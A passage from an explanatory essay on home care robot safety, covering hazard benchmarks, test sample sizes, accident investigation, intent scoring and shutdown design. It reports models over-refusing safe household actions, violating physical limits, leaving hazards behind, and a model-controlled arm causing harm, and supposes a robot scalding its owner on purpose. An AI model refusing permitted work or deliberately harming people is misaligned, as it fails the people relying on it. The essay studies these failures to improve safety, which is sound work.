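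A checker can apply most of these given an image and an instruction. The general sentence still covers tricks that nobody thought to list, such as a sudden noise.

### Testing whether models recognise danger

Before relying on any of these rules, the manufacturer needs to know whether the model can recognise the situations they describe. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested this with ASIMOV-2.0, the three-part successor to the benchmark that Sermanet and colleagues had used.

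The first consists of 319 short written scenarios based on hospital reports. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to identify the most likely injury and its severity, then judge whether a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother, would remove, reduce, increase or not change the risk.

The second part uses 287 computer-generated videos, each five to ten seconds long. About a third of them show a realistic injury, and the model has to find the last moment at which a robot could have prevented it. The third part has 164 images, each with a limit on what the robot can do. For example, the model may have to point to the objects that the robot may pick up if it can't lift anything over 20 kilograms. Pointing to a heavier object counts as a violation.

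In September 2025, the results were:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Naming the likeliest injury from text | 92.3% correct, averaged over GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Judging whether the injury would be highly severe | 88.7% correct, averaged over the same three |
| Judging what an action does to the risk | 74% correct for the top models |
| Judging how severe the injury would be after the action | 66% correct for the top models |
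| Respecting the robot's physical limits | Violations in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |

The models were therefore much better at naming a danger than at judging what to do about it, which is what a robot mostly needs to do. They also did worse with video than with text. The gap was 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5, but smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment to intervene were off by an average of 0.75 seconds. A cup dropped from one metre hits the floor in about 0.45 seconds, so an error of that size can easily determine whether a robot catches it. Smaller models generally did worse, which matters because a robot that must react quickly may not have time to query a large model over the internet.

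Fairly modest training improved one of these results. Jindal and colleagues gave a robotics model 200 examples in which it had to list every object in the picture and mark whether each one met the robot's limits before answering. After this and some further training that penalized violations, the model broke the limits less often than any of the major models they had tested.

### Gemini Robotics ER 2

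Companies have since replaced the models in that comparison. In July 2026, Google released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that processes continuous video, plans a task and passes each movement to a second model that controls the motors. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that it did better than its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. In their tests, it stopped a humanoid robot when somebody came close and restarted the robot's work once the area was clear.

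Google introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, at the same time. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the benchmark as a test of whether the planning model refuses unsafe movements, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. These abilities are closer to what the home robot needs than the ability to name injuries. If the mother asks for a cup that is behind a boiling pan, the robot should recognise the problem and ask her what to do.

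Google DeepMind is making these claims about its own product, and it is cautious about them elsewhere. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* states that the feature that stops the robot when people enter its area is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits using the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare and other settings where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. A robot that carries boiling water and physically supports a frail woman seems to fall under that prohibition.

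A high score for stopping near people is also little help to the mother's family in judging handovers and lifts, when the robot has to come close and she is most likely to get hurt.

Moreover, a benchmark tests only the model, not the whole robot that the mother lives with. For this reason, *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots after they go into use, calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient. A good score doesn't certify the complete robot or establish what it is authorised to do at a particular site. A robot whose model passes every question could still drop a cup because its gripper is worn.

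Timing also remains a weakness. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 found the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. If a kettle fills a 250-millilitre cup in five seconds, stopping 0.96 seconds late adds 48 millilitres of hot water.

### Recognising a hazard and planning around it

A robot may identify every hazard correctly when asked and still fail to avoid one partway through a task. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, October 2026) measures this difference. In its benchmark, a model first classifies a single action as safe or unsafe in a particular room, then plans a whole household task, such as boiling a potato or making coffee with milk.

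The first part has 1,000 examples, half of them safe. The second has 243 tasks in rooms with an average of 96 objects and 12 potential hazards. To microwave a slice of potato, for instance, the model may have to detect that a metal spoon is in the microwave, that one potato has expired and that the plate is dirty. Every task has at least one safe plan. A simulator carries out the model's plan step by step, checking for hazards before each action and again at the end for hazards such as a stove left on.

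Farag and colleagues tested nine models. Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, did best on single actions, with 92.6% correct. But even with help, it avoided every hazard in only about half of its plans, and fewer than a third of them were both safe and successful.

They also compared different kinds of help. The model could get written safety guidelines, worked examples of safe plans, or both. It could also look over its own plan for hazards and revise it, with the guidelines and examples still in the prompt. The figures are the share of tasks that the model completed without causing a hazard:

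| Model | No safety help | Guidelines | Guidelines and examples | Both, then revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.8% | 67.5% | 76.1% | 78.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.9% | 44.9% | 53.5% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.1% | 43.2% | 53.1% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.6% | 16.9% | 31.3% | 30.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 12.8% | 26.8% | 29.2% |

The most useful result for anyone writing a robot constitution is probably that written guidelines nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score but hardly helped Qwen3-32B or Llama, which improved more with examples. A manufacturer that plans to run a smaller model inside the robot should therefore include examples of the rule in use, such as a complete handover with the lid on, and test whether the text has any effect.

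The scores don't directly measure how often robots would injure people. A plan can fail because the robot used a dirty plate or left a cupboard open, which most families would forgive. But the simulator gave every model a complete and correct written description of the room. A real robot has to work out from its cameras that the spoon is metal, so it could miss hazards that these models avoided. Companies had also released newer models than the nine tested by the time the benchmark came out, and those may plan better.

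The models weren't reliably more careful about serious hazards than minor ones. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still caused roughly 15% of the hazards in the second-highest severity category, which includes switching on a microwave with a sponge inside. Gemini 3 Pro more often went wrong at the end of a task. In 62% of its unsafe tasks after revision, it had left a hazard behind, such as an appliance that was still on.

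### Refusing too much

A robot that refuses every request for tea will never scald anyone, so tests have to count wrong refusals as well as wrong actions. In the single-action part of CAPSafe, the most cautious model rejected nearly everything dangerous and a good deal that was safe:

| Model | Unsafe actions it rejected | Safe actions it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.4% | 84.0% |
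| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 93.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 89.6% |

If a home robot misjudged ordinary requests as often as Gemini 3 Pro misjudged the safe actions, the mother would miss two or three of her ten cups a day. Ordinary requests are probably easier to judge than these examples, which the researchers selected for variety, but even one wrong refusal a day might make her stop using the robot.

*LEASH* (2026) found a similar problem with real machines. Its benchmark has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on physical robots. In the physical tasks, some models became overly cautious when people were present, as someone always is when a robot helps a person out of a chair.

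Other tests have found the opposite failure. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites an older benchmark on which the most cautious agent using GPT-4 rejected only 10% of detailed hazardous tasks. It also reports a much more recent trial in which GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, controlled a physical arm and produced the harmful outcome in all five tasks. Researchers ran each task only once, so the result doesn't show how often this would happen, but it does show that a more capable model isn't necessarily more careful.

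Neither the refusal rates nor the hazard counts measure intent. In CAPSafe, a robot that leaves the stove on because it forgot gets the same score as one that leaves it on to drive the mother out of the kitchen. SafeActBench, another benchmark described in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, comes a little closer by scoring whether the evidence available at the time justified an action, separately from whether the action turned out well. That could help identify recklessness, but SafeActBench doesn't cover robots or measure the purpose of an action.

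To measure intent, a benchmark would need the paired runs described earlier, with the suspected outcome guaranteed in the second.

### Thirty thousand clean handovers

Benchmarks are also far too small to confirm the low accident rates that a home robot needs. In the earlier example, each handover of hot tea had a 1-in-10,000 chance of scalding the mother. Even if a robot completes every test handover in a benchmark without a scald, the manufacturer can't conclude that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000.

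If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of n clean handovers in a row would be 0.9999ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the manufacturer needs n to be large enough that such a run would happen no more than 5% of the time:

0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

That is about 30,000 handovers. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate, so showing that serious injuries happen less than once in 50,000 handovers takes about 150,000 handovers with no serious injuries. By the same reasoning, a perfect score on the 319 written scenarios in ASIMOV-2.0 would only show that a model's error rate on such questions is below about 1%.

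A single scald during the test makes it longer:

| Scalds during the test | Handovers needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |

The manufacturer has to choose one of these rows before testing starts. If it keeps testing after each scald until the results are good enough to pass, it gets more chances to pass and the 95% no longer holds.

Good robots can easily fail the version of the test that allows no scalds. A robot that averages one scald per 20,000 handovers is twice as safe as required, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 handovers without a scald. For a robot that averages one per 100,000, the chance is 74%. A manufacturer that expects its robot to be only slightly safer than the limit should therefore plan a longer test that allows a few scalds.

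At 20 handovers a day, the mother's robot would need more than four years to complete the test. A laboratory with 100 robots, each making 300 handovers a day, could finish in one day. It could use lukewarm water and an artificial hand with sensors, and count any spill that would have burned a person if the water had been hot.

The calculation assumes that the handovers are independent and that the tests resemble real use. Thirty thousand handovers to the same motionless hand are much weaker evidence than 30,000 to people who reach early, have a tremor or turn to answer the phone. A manufacturer that changes the robot's policy, for example by retraining it as in SafeVLA, also has to restart the count unless it can show that the change doesn't affect handovers.

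### Predicting behaviour in a new home

Even a robot that passes may behave differently in a home that doesn't resemble the laboratory. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* proves how much observers can infer about an agent's behaviour in a new setting from what it did in an old one. The proof generously assumes that the agent always chooses the action its own causal model rates highest, and that this model correctly predicts the results of each action in the old setting.

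In the paper's example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. Observers know how every treatment turned out. They then want to use the system for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two causal models fit everything the observers have seen but favour different treatments for these patients, and nobody can tell from the records which model the system has learned.

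Observers can sometimes rule out an action. In the simplest case, where each action either succeeds or fails, they can be sure that the agent won't choose A in the new setting if there is some alternative B for which

P(condition present and B succeeds) + P(condition present and A fails) > 1

The condition is whatever will always be present in the new setting. The first probability comes from the occasions when the agent did B, and the second from the occasions when it did A.

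Suppose the robot succeeds when it delivers tea without a spill, and it is going to a home where the kitchen floor is always damp. In the laboratory, the floor was damp on 10% of days. Even if going slowly always worked on those days and hurrying always failed, the sum would be only 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the testers couldn't rule out hurrying. If the floor had been damp on 80% of days, and on those days slow deliveries succeeded and hurried ones failed nine times out of ten, the sum would be 0.72 + 0.72 = 1.44, and they could rule it out. Neither probability can exceed the share of damp days, so the sum can exceed 1, as the test requires, only if the floor was damp more than half the time.

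The damp days in the laboratory prove little, because the floor may have been damp only when a cleaner had just mopped it and moved the furniture aside. The robot's model could then attribute the spills to the moved furniture, and predict that hurrying is safe on a damp floor when the furniture is in its usual place.

The best remedy is to make the floor damp on purpose, with the furniture in its usual place, and watch what the robot does. Testers can do the same for any other condition they think of. Before delivery, they could ask the household about rugs, pets, poor lighting and how the mother reaches for a cup, then reproduce what they can. They could also limit the robot to cooler drinks for its first few weeks in the home.

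The paper also proves that observers can't tell from behaviour alone how much harm an agent expects its actions to cause. A robot that puts the walking stick away to tidy the room could leave the same record of where the stick was as one that does it to keep the mother in her chair. To distinguish them, the manufacturer would also have to record what each robot predicted when it picked up the stick.

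## Telling an accident from intended harm after an injury

Suppose the robot brings the mother her tea and the tea ends up in her lap. She tells her daughter that the robot poured it on her because she was trying to get up. She may be right, or a wheel may have caught on the rug. The scald would look the same either way, so an investigator has to find out why the robot moved as it did.

### Five questions about one scald

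The investigator can work through five questions, each of which needs different records:

| Question | Records needed | What they might show |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Motor commands, joint positions, photographs of the room, witness statements | Whether the wheel slipped before the cup tipped |
| What did the robot detect? | Camera images, force readings, the labels its software gave to objects | Whether it had identified her lap or mistaken it for a table |
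| What did it predict? | Its estimated chance of each injury | Whether it expected a scald |
| What else could it have done? | The other actions it considered, and a working copy of the policy | Whether it could have put the cup down first |
| Did the harm serve its objective? | Its reward or instructions, and reruns of the scene | Whether it gained anything from keeping her seated |

The answers narrow down the fault. If the robot never detected the mother, it can't have poured the tea to scald her, though the manufacturer may have been negligent. If it detected her, predicted a 1-in-20 chance of a scald and poured anyway, it was reckless. Only the answer to the last question can show that it scalded her on purpose. The investigator can answer that question with the earlier behavioural test, by rerunning the scene in a simulator with the mother certain to stay in her chair.

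The reruns need the exact version of the policy that was running that afternoon. If the manufacturer updates the robot overnight and keeps no copy, nobody can answer the last two questions properly.

### A recorder like an aircraft's

In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) warned that a family in this position would depend entirely on the manufacturer's goodwill, and that the manufacturer might also lack the tools to investigate. Like Murphy and Woods, they want every robot to carry a recorder, which they call an *ethical black box*. It would store time-stamped data in a unit built to survive accidents, overwriting the oldest data when full.

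They listed what it should record on Pepper, a humanoid robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors:

- camera images, sound and touches on its screen
- commands to the motors and the positions of the joints
- whatever the robot said or displayed
- its battery level, network connection and location
- the high-level decisions its software made.

Ideally it would also keep the audio of each spoken order and the speech recogniser's transcript. If the mother said "don't pour it yet" and the recogniser missed the first word, the investigator could find the mistake in minutes.

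*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea of an ethical black box into a draft open standard that covers near misses as well as accidents.

An investigator can answer the first two questions from sensor and motor data, but not the other three. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) therefore proposes that the recorder also store the internal states of the robot's "ethical governor", the part that checks actions against its rules. This would work well for a robot with a consequence engine, but a learned policy may not calculate anything as easy to read as that engine's danger scores. If the robot uses a learned policy, the recorder should store everything the policy received as input, so that an investigator can run it again and change one thing at a time.

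Deciding how long to keep the data is harder. Flight recorders typically hold 17 to 25 hours, and a car's recorder may hold only 30 seconds. Thirty seconds would cover the spill but not the previous month, when the robot may have spilled something whenever the mother tried to stand. But a month of video would also show her dressing and washing. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* left open what to record, how often, for how long and how to protect privacy.

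One compromise would be to keep video for a day, or longer if somebody reports an injury, and a plain log of decisions and predictions for a year. At 200 bytes a second, a year's log would take up about 6.3 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card.

### Why Rose's robot raised no alarm

Winfield and colleagues used an invented case to show how an investigation might go. Rose, an elderly woman with a robot that fetches drinks, climbs on a chair to reach a cupboard and falls. The robot should call for help but doesn't. A neighbour eventually finds her, and a paramedic notices the robot wandering aimlessly.

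The investigators use *why-because analysis*. They list the facts, including things that should have happened but didn't, then link each one to its causes. They check each link by asking whether the effect would still have happened without the cause. The result is a graph with the accident at the top.

Rose's graph has two accidents at the top, her fall and the missing alarm. The robot had nothing to do with the fall. The alarm failed for several reasons:

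- The robot was too far away to hear her.
- Disinfectant had almost certainly damaged its sensors.
- Its connection to the hub that links the devices in her home had been cutting out for a day.
- Rose had forgotten her alarm bracelet, which wouldn't have worked anyway because it also relied on the hub.

The robot had asked aloud for help with its connection, but Rose probably didn't understand the problem. The investigators recommend adding a backup mobile connection and messaging an engineer instead of her.

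The retirement complex had told the cleaner to wipe the robot with disinfectant every week, but she could easily be blamed for doing so. Winfield and colleagues cite M. C. Elish's term *moral crumple zones* for people in her position, who take the blame for failures they didn't fully control. A why-because graph makes such blame less likely because it includes the instruction as well as the wiping.

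*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a practice run of the method with real equipment. Volunteers acted out an accident with a wearable robotic frame. Other volunteers then interviewed them and compared their accounts with the black-box data.

These investigations aim to prevent the next accident. In aviation, investigators may not use what they collect to punish people or support legal claims, which encourages witnesses to speak openly. A rule with a penalty also requires an inquiry to decide whether the robot broke it. The two inquiries could share the recorder's data, which doesn't depend on anybody's willingness to talk, but interviews with the manufacturer's engineers should probably stay with the safety inquiry. The inquiry into the rule could use a graph like the one Mukherjee and Chang propose, which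 traces the links between people, organisations and AI systems.

The manufacturer should not run either inquiry. Winfield and colleagues would include one of its senior engineers on the team, which needs the company's data and expertise, but they want an independent investigator in charge. In 2020, Britain had an agency to investigate aircraft accidents but no comparable one for home robots, and they doubted that the country's care and workplace regulators had the expertise.

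### A score for intent

The question about the robot's objective is the hardest to answer from records, because a learned policy seldom contains a stated goal. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) instead compares what the robot did with the most and least harmful things it could have done.

For a given situation, a computer calculates three probabilities of the harm: the lowest that any policy in a comparison set could achieve, the highest, and the one under the robot's own policy. Two numbers follow:

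scope of agency = highest − lowest

intention-quotient = (robot's − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The *scope of agency* is how much the robot could affect the outcome. The *intention-quotient* is a score that is 0 if the robot did all it could to avoid the harm and 1 if it did all it could to cause it.

Suppose the mother starts to get up while the robot is holding her tea. The most careful policy still has a 0.02 chance of scalding her, because she may knock the cup herself. A policy that tries to scald her has only a 0.62 chance of succeeding, because she may move away in time. The scope is the difference between these chances, 0.60. A robot with a 0.05 chance of scalding her scores (0.05 − 0.02) / 0.60 = 0.05, and one with a 0.56 chance scores (0.56 − 0.02) / 0.60 = 0.9.

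In their experiments, Cano Córdoba and colleagues required a scope of at least 0.5 before drawing any conclusion. They then counted a score of 0.75 or more as evidence of intentional behaviour and 0.25 or less as evidence of non-intentional behaviour. Scores in between were inconclusive. By these thresholds, there is evidence that the second robot meant to scald her and that the first didn't.

The scope requirement prevents unfair findings. Once the cup is slipping, the owner's chance of injury might range only from 0.90 to 0.95, depending on what the robot does. A robot at 0.95 would score 1, even though the best policy could hardly have helped her.

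An accident usually involves a series of moments, so the method averages the scores, giving more weight to moments with a larger scope. Suppose the second robot scores 0.9 as the mother gets up, with a scope of 0.60, and 0.2 as the cup slips, with a scope of 0.05. The combined score is

(0.60 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2) / (0.60 + 0.05) ≈ 0.85

The scope, however, is a plain average, (0.60 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.325, which is below 0.5. Including one moment when the robot could do almost nothing turns evidence of intent into an inconclusive result. The investigator should therefore decide where the series starts and ends before calculating anything.

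### Three cars and a pedestrian

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tried the method on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian at a crossing. The road was slippery, and a parked truck blocked the car's view. In the original scene the car scored 0.73, but its scope was only 0.18, so the result was inconclusive.

They then generated similar scenes, five at a time, varying how slippery the road was, how cautiously the pedestrian behaved and whether the truck was there. The car had more control over whether it hit anybody when the road was dry and the view was clear, so its behaviour in those scenes was better evidence of its intent. After 20 extra scenes, which took about five minutes on an ordinary computer, they had enough evidence to conclude that the car had hit the pedestrian intentionally.

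They compared it with two other cars. *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, explains how he and his colleagues had designed all three:

| Design | Scenes analysed | Scope | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives to the end of the street and hits the pedestrian if it can | 21 | 0.52 | 0.86 | Evidence of intent |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.64 | 0.53 | Inconclusive |
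| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.50 | 0.14 | Evidence of no intent |

The results match the designs. The thesis suggests that recklessness and negligence tend to produce middle scores, because a reckless driver pays no attention to the pedestrian's position, while a hostile one waits until the pedestrian is vulnerable.

Three home-made cars in one street are still a small test, and the thesis calls its thresholds "reasonable arbitrary choices". It suggests adjusting them to the standard of proof, so that a criminal case would require more than a civil one. The printed definition of a collision also seems to say "or" where it should say "and". It requires the car and the pedestrian to be within 5 metres of each other along the road *or* across it, so the car would "hit" someone 40 metres ahead in the same lane.

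### Why a high score is not proof

The score measures what a policy tends to do and does not account for what the robot believes. The thesis describes a car that misreads speed limits of 30 as 80. It speeds up where it should slow down, so it scores as if it meant to break the limit, although it is trying to obey. A home robot that mistook the mother's lap for a table would also score high for scalding her.

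Cano Córdoba thinks the finding still has value, because this fault has the same effect on other road users as deliberate speeding. That is a good reason to take the car off the road. But retraining the car to respect speed limits would repair the wrong part. The records of what the robot detected would identify the real fault.

A high score also doesn't show whether the harm was the robot's purpose or a side effect. The robot that pushed the mother out of the doorway bruised her every time. No policy could be more likely to bruise her, so the robot scores 1 for the bruise, even though the earlier test showed that it intended only to move her. The investigator therefore needs both the score and that test.

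Both the score and the test also depend on a good model of the home. For the score, someone also has to convert a learned policy into a form that the program can check and choose the comparison set. In the driving study, the set excluded cars that stopped with no pedestrian within 15 metres. Without such a limit, a car that never moved would have the lowest possible risk, and in the tea example, so would a robot that never left its charger.

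### Deaths and injuries so far

An investigator should also know how robots usually hurt people. Robert Williams, who died at a Ford casting plant in January 1979, is believed to be the first person killed by an industrial robot. Winfield and colleagues collected the main counts since then, all of them now old:

| Source | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|
| US workplace safety regulator (OSHA), search for "robot" | From 1984 to about 2020 | 43 accidents, 29 of them fatal |
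| US workplace safety research institute (NIOSH) | 1992–2015 | 61 deaths |
| Study of severe accidents in Finland | 1989–2006 | 25 accidents, 3 of them fatal |
| Reports on robotic surgery to the US Food and Drug Administration | 2000–2013 | 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths in over 1.75 million procedures |

The first two rows show how incomplete these records are. NIOSH found twice as many deaths as the OSHA search, over a shorter period. Injuries from home robots are even harder to count. Winfield and colleagues knew that a security robot had bruised a child's leg in a shopping mall only because a national newspaper reported it.

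The Finnish study tells us the most about causes. Only about 20% of the accidents happened while the robot was running normally, and many happened while somebody was dealing with a fault. Poor safeguards were a common cause, and in most cases the robot moved in a way the worker didn't expect. So at home, the mother may be in most danger when she tries to free a jammed gripper.

Humanoid robots have a shorter record. Mint reported in 2026 that their makers knew of no case in which one had seriously hurt or killed someone. The makers have an interest in saying so, and some humanoids now weigh nearly 90 kilograms. The article also mentioned a humanoid that danced out of control in a restaurant. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) reported that a G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree, injured a child in March when it swung its arm during a dance at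 a festival in Shanxi Province.

In the best-known case, a G1 kicked a small boy in the stomach during a martial arts show at an amusement park in Xinjiang, and a video of it spread in June. According to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026), the boy wasn't seriously hurt, but his mother complained that staff were slow to react. A month earlier, another robot tripped at a school sports day in the same region and started kicking at the performers around it.

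Neither these reports nor Winfield and colleagues mention an official finding that a robot hurt someone intentionally. The kick has a simpler explanation than intent. Lim wrote that people programme the moves for such shows in advance and that robots like the G1 are still poor at recognising and avoiding sudden changes around them. If so, the robot would have kicked at that point in the routine whether or not anybody was standing there.

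A score based on one moment can mislead. As the robot began its spin, a careful policy could have stopped, a hostile one could have hit the boy, and the routine was going to hit him, so the routine scores 1. But if he might have stood in any of eight places around the robot, and the kick reaches only one of them, the routine scores 1 in that place and 0 in the other seven, an average of 0.125. A hostile robot would have turned towards him wherever he was, so the low average is evidence that the kick wasn't intentional.

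That calculation wouldn't clear the organisers, who let children stand within reach of a kicking machine. A proper investigation would also need to obtain the programme of moves and establish whether somebody was controlling the robot remotely.

### What an owner's complaint can show

People who watched the video reached different conclusions. One commenter quoted by NDTV claimed the robot "knew exactly what it was doing", while another blamed the boy for not moving. East Idaho News' *You have to see this! Child kicked by robot at amusement park* (2026) quoted someone who defended the robot by saying the child was too close. It also described how the robot stepped back after the kick, stood still for a few seconds and backed away again. Those movements could have been the next part of the routine, though they might look like shock or guilt.

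A few online comments can't show how often people attribute intent to robots, or why they do. Cano Córdoba writes in the thesis that properly validating the score would require an experiment in which people judge the intentions of different agents, and leaves that experiment to others. So a manufacturer shouldn't assume that a low score will match the owner's impression, or that her impression is foolish if it doesn't.

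The manufacturer should have to preserve the records once the mother complains, but her complaint shouldn't be enough to settle what the robot intended. Her surprise proves little, since ordinary robot movements surprised trained workers in Finland. Her memory may also be incomplete. In the invented case, Rose couldn't remember where the robot was when she fell, and her neighbour was too shocked to notice it.

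Her most useful evidence is what she was doing just before the spill and whether it has happened before. "It spills whenever I try to get up" is more helpful than "it did it on purpose" because the investigator can check it. Suppose the log shows 3 spills in 40 handovers while she was getting up and 1 in 4,000 while she stayed seated. The rate is 300 times higher when she gets up, and the investigator should find out why.

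It could still be an accident, because getting up brings her arm closer to the cup. The investigator could repeat the handover with lukewarm water and a dummy that leans forward in the same way but is strapped into the chair. The robot would need to be able to detect the strap. If the robot still spills the water, the movement is probably causing it to spill by accident. If it stops spilling, the mother may have been right.

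## Shutdown after a violation, and other remedies

While the investigator reruns the scene, somebody has to decide what to do with the robot. The proposed rule has a simple answer, which is that a robot that intentionally harms its owner must shut down. But "shutdown" can mean three different things:

- A *preventive stop* halts the robot before it hurts anyone, as when Gemini Robotics ER 2 stopped a humanoid because somebody had come close.
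- An *emergency stop* halts the robot while it is hurting someone, so that the injury gets no worse.
- *Permanent deactivation* takes the robot out of service after an injury, so that it can't injure anyone again.

A preventive stop achieves the most, but it doesn't suit every job. Many factory robots shut down as soon as a person comes near, according to The Conversation, but a care robot might have to catch an old person who is falling. Some newer robots have milder responses. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that Digit 5, a workplace humanoid from Agility Robotics, can move out of people's way, stand still or lower itself into a seated position.

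An emergency stop helps with injuries that take time, such as crushing, but does little about a scald, because hot tea lands in a fraction of a second.

Permanent deactivation, too, comes too late to prevent the scald, which is the most obvious objection to it. It may still prevent another scald if the fault is in that particular robot. If the rule covers failed attempts, deactivation can also happen before anyone is injured.

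The rule doesn't specify who shuts the robot down. In the simplest version, a monitoring program detects a violation and deactivates the robot without anyone's approval. This version has several problems.

### When stopping causes the injury

Suppose the robot has lifted the mother halfway out of her chair when the monitor detects a violation. What happens to her depends on how the robot stops. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories:

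| Category | What the machine does | What happens to the mother |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts the power to its motors at once | She drops, unless brakes lock the arms |
| 1 | Comes to a controlled halt, then cuts the power | The robot can lower her first, if its engineers made that part of the halt |
| 2 | Comes to a controlled halt and keeps the power on | The robot holds her where she is |

The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. Brakes that lock when the power fails would hold the mother up, but if the robot's arm had trapped her hand against the table, they would keep it trapped.

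A two-legged robot that loses power can also "fall over and crush you," a safety engineer said in a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. The German company Neura Robotics makes one that weighs 80 kilograms. If its centre of mass is 90 centimetres up, a fall could release up to about 700 joules, as much as a 7-kilogram bowling ball dropped from 10 metres. Neura's founder said that the robot tries to recover its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like a building in a controlled demolition.

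ISO is writing a safety standard for dynamically stable robots. According to ZDNet Korea, Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, explained the need for it at the Humanoid TechCon conference. She said that a statically stable robot stays upright without power, while a dynamically stable one has to keep controlling its balance. The project began in May 2025, involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries, and should produce a standard around May 2028. The committee draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, applies only to industrial workplaces, so it won't cover how a two-legged care robot should stop in someone's home.

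The mother's robot has wheels, so it is much less likely to topple, but it can still drop her. That is a good reason to delay cutting the power, but not to continue the task. The manufacturer can define in advance a safe state for each task, which the robot must reach before it turns off its motors. A robot holding a cup puts it down, and a robot holding the mother lowers her into the chair.

### The car that moved again

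To move to a safe state, a robot has to detect correctly what has just happened, and it may fail to do so after a collision. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked, hit her, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it set off again and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs these events from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

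The car's maneuver was meant to make the situation safer. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose whether to stay put or pull out of traffic based on the type of collision. It mistook this one for a side impact, so the car pulled over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles concluded that pulling over had likely made the woman's injuries worse, according to Anchorage Daily News (2023).

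The car was trying to reach what engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop, which isn't necessarily the least risky option. A camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The car stopped early only because her body made a wheel slip, which the software registered as a fault. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

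A home robot could make the same mistake. Suppose it bumps into the mother, she falls across its base, and it mistakes the collision for a bump against furniture. If its safe state is "parked on the charger", it will drag her across the kitchen to get there.

Supporters of automatic shutdown could also fairly cite this case, because the car would have done less damage if it had stopped and stayed stopped. When it did stop, with a tyre on the woman's leg, the emergency crew asked Cruise's remote staff to keep it still until they had freed her. Koopman recommends that a vehicle stay still after a collision until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath, and that it wait briefly for remote help. Cruise's staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving by then.

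After an unexplained contact, a home robot should normally hold still, ease any grip that is pressing on someone, and call a person. It should act on its own only if waiting is clearly worse, for example if it is tipping a kettle over someone.

### A hundred false alarms for every violation

Intentional harm should be very rare, which makes it hard to detect reliably. Suppose a robot commits one violation per million interactions, and the monitor catches every violation but also raises a false alarm once in 10,000 interactions. A million interactions would then produce one correct shutdown and about 100 mistaken ones, so only about 1% of shutdowns would be correct.

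If the robot has 200 interactions a day with the mother, the monitor will wrongly deactivate it after about 50 days on average. A true violation would take nearly 14 years to occur. Long before then, the family would probably have returned the robot or found a way to switch off the monitor.

A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms but might miss the real violation. It is better to limit the first response to a two-minute pause while somebody checks the alarm. The 7 or so false alarms a year would then leave the mother without the robot for about a quarter of an hour in total. Permanent deactivation needs much stronger evidence. For nine out of ten deactivations to be correct, the check after the alarm could wrongly confirm only 1 in 900 false alarms, and it would have to confirm the real violation.

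No monitor inside the robot is likely to do that for intent, and even an investigator's intention score can be inconclusive. So the automatic part of the rule should depend on things sensors can measure, such as force, and leave intent to an investigator.

### Ten thousand robots with the same policy

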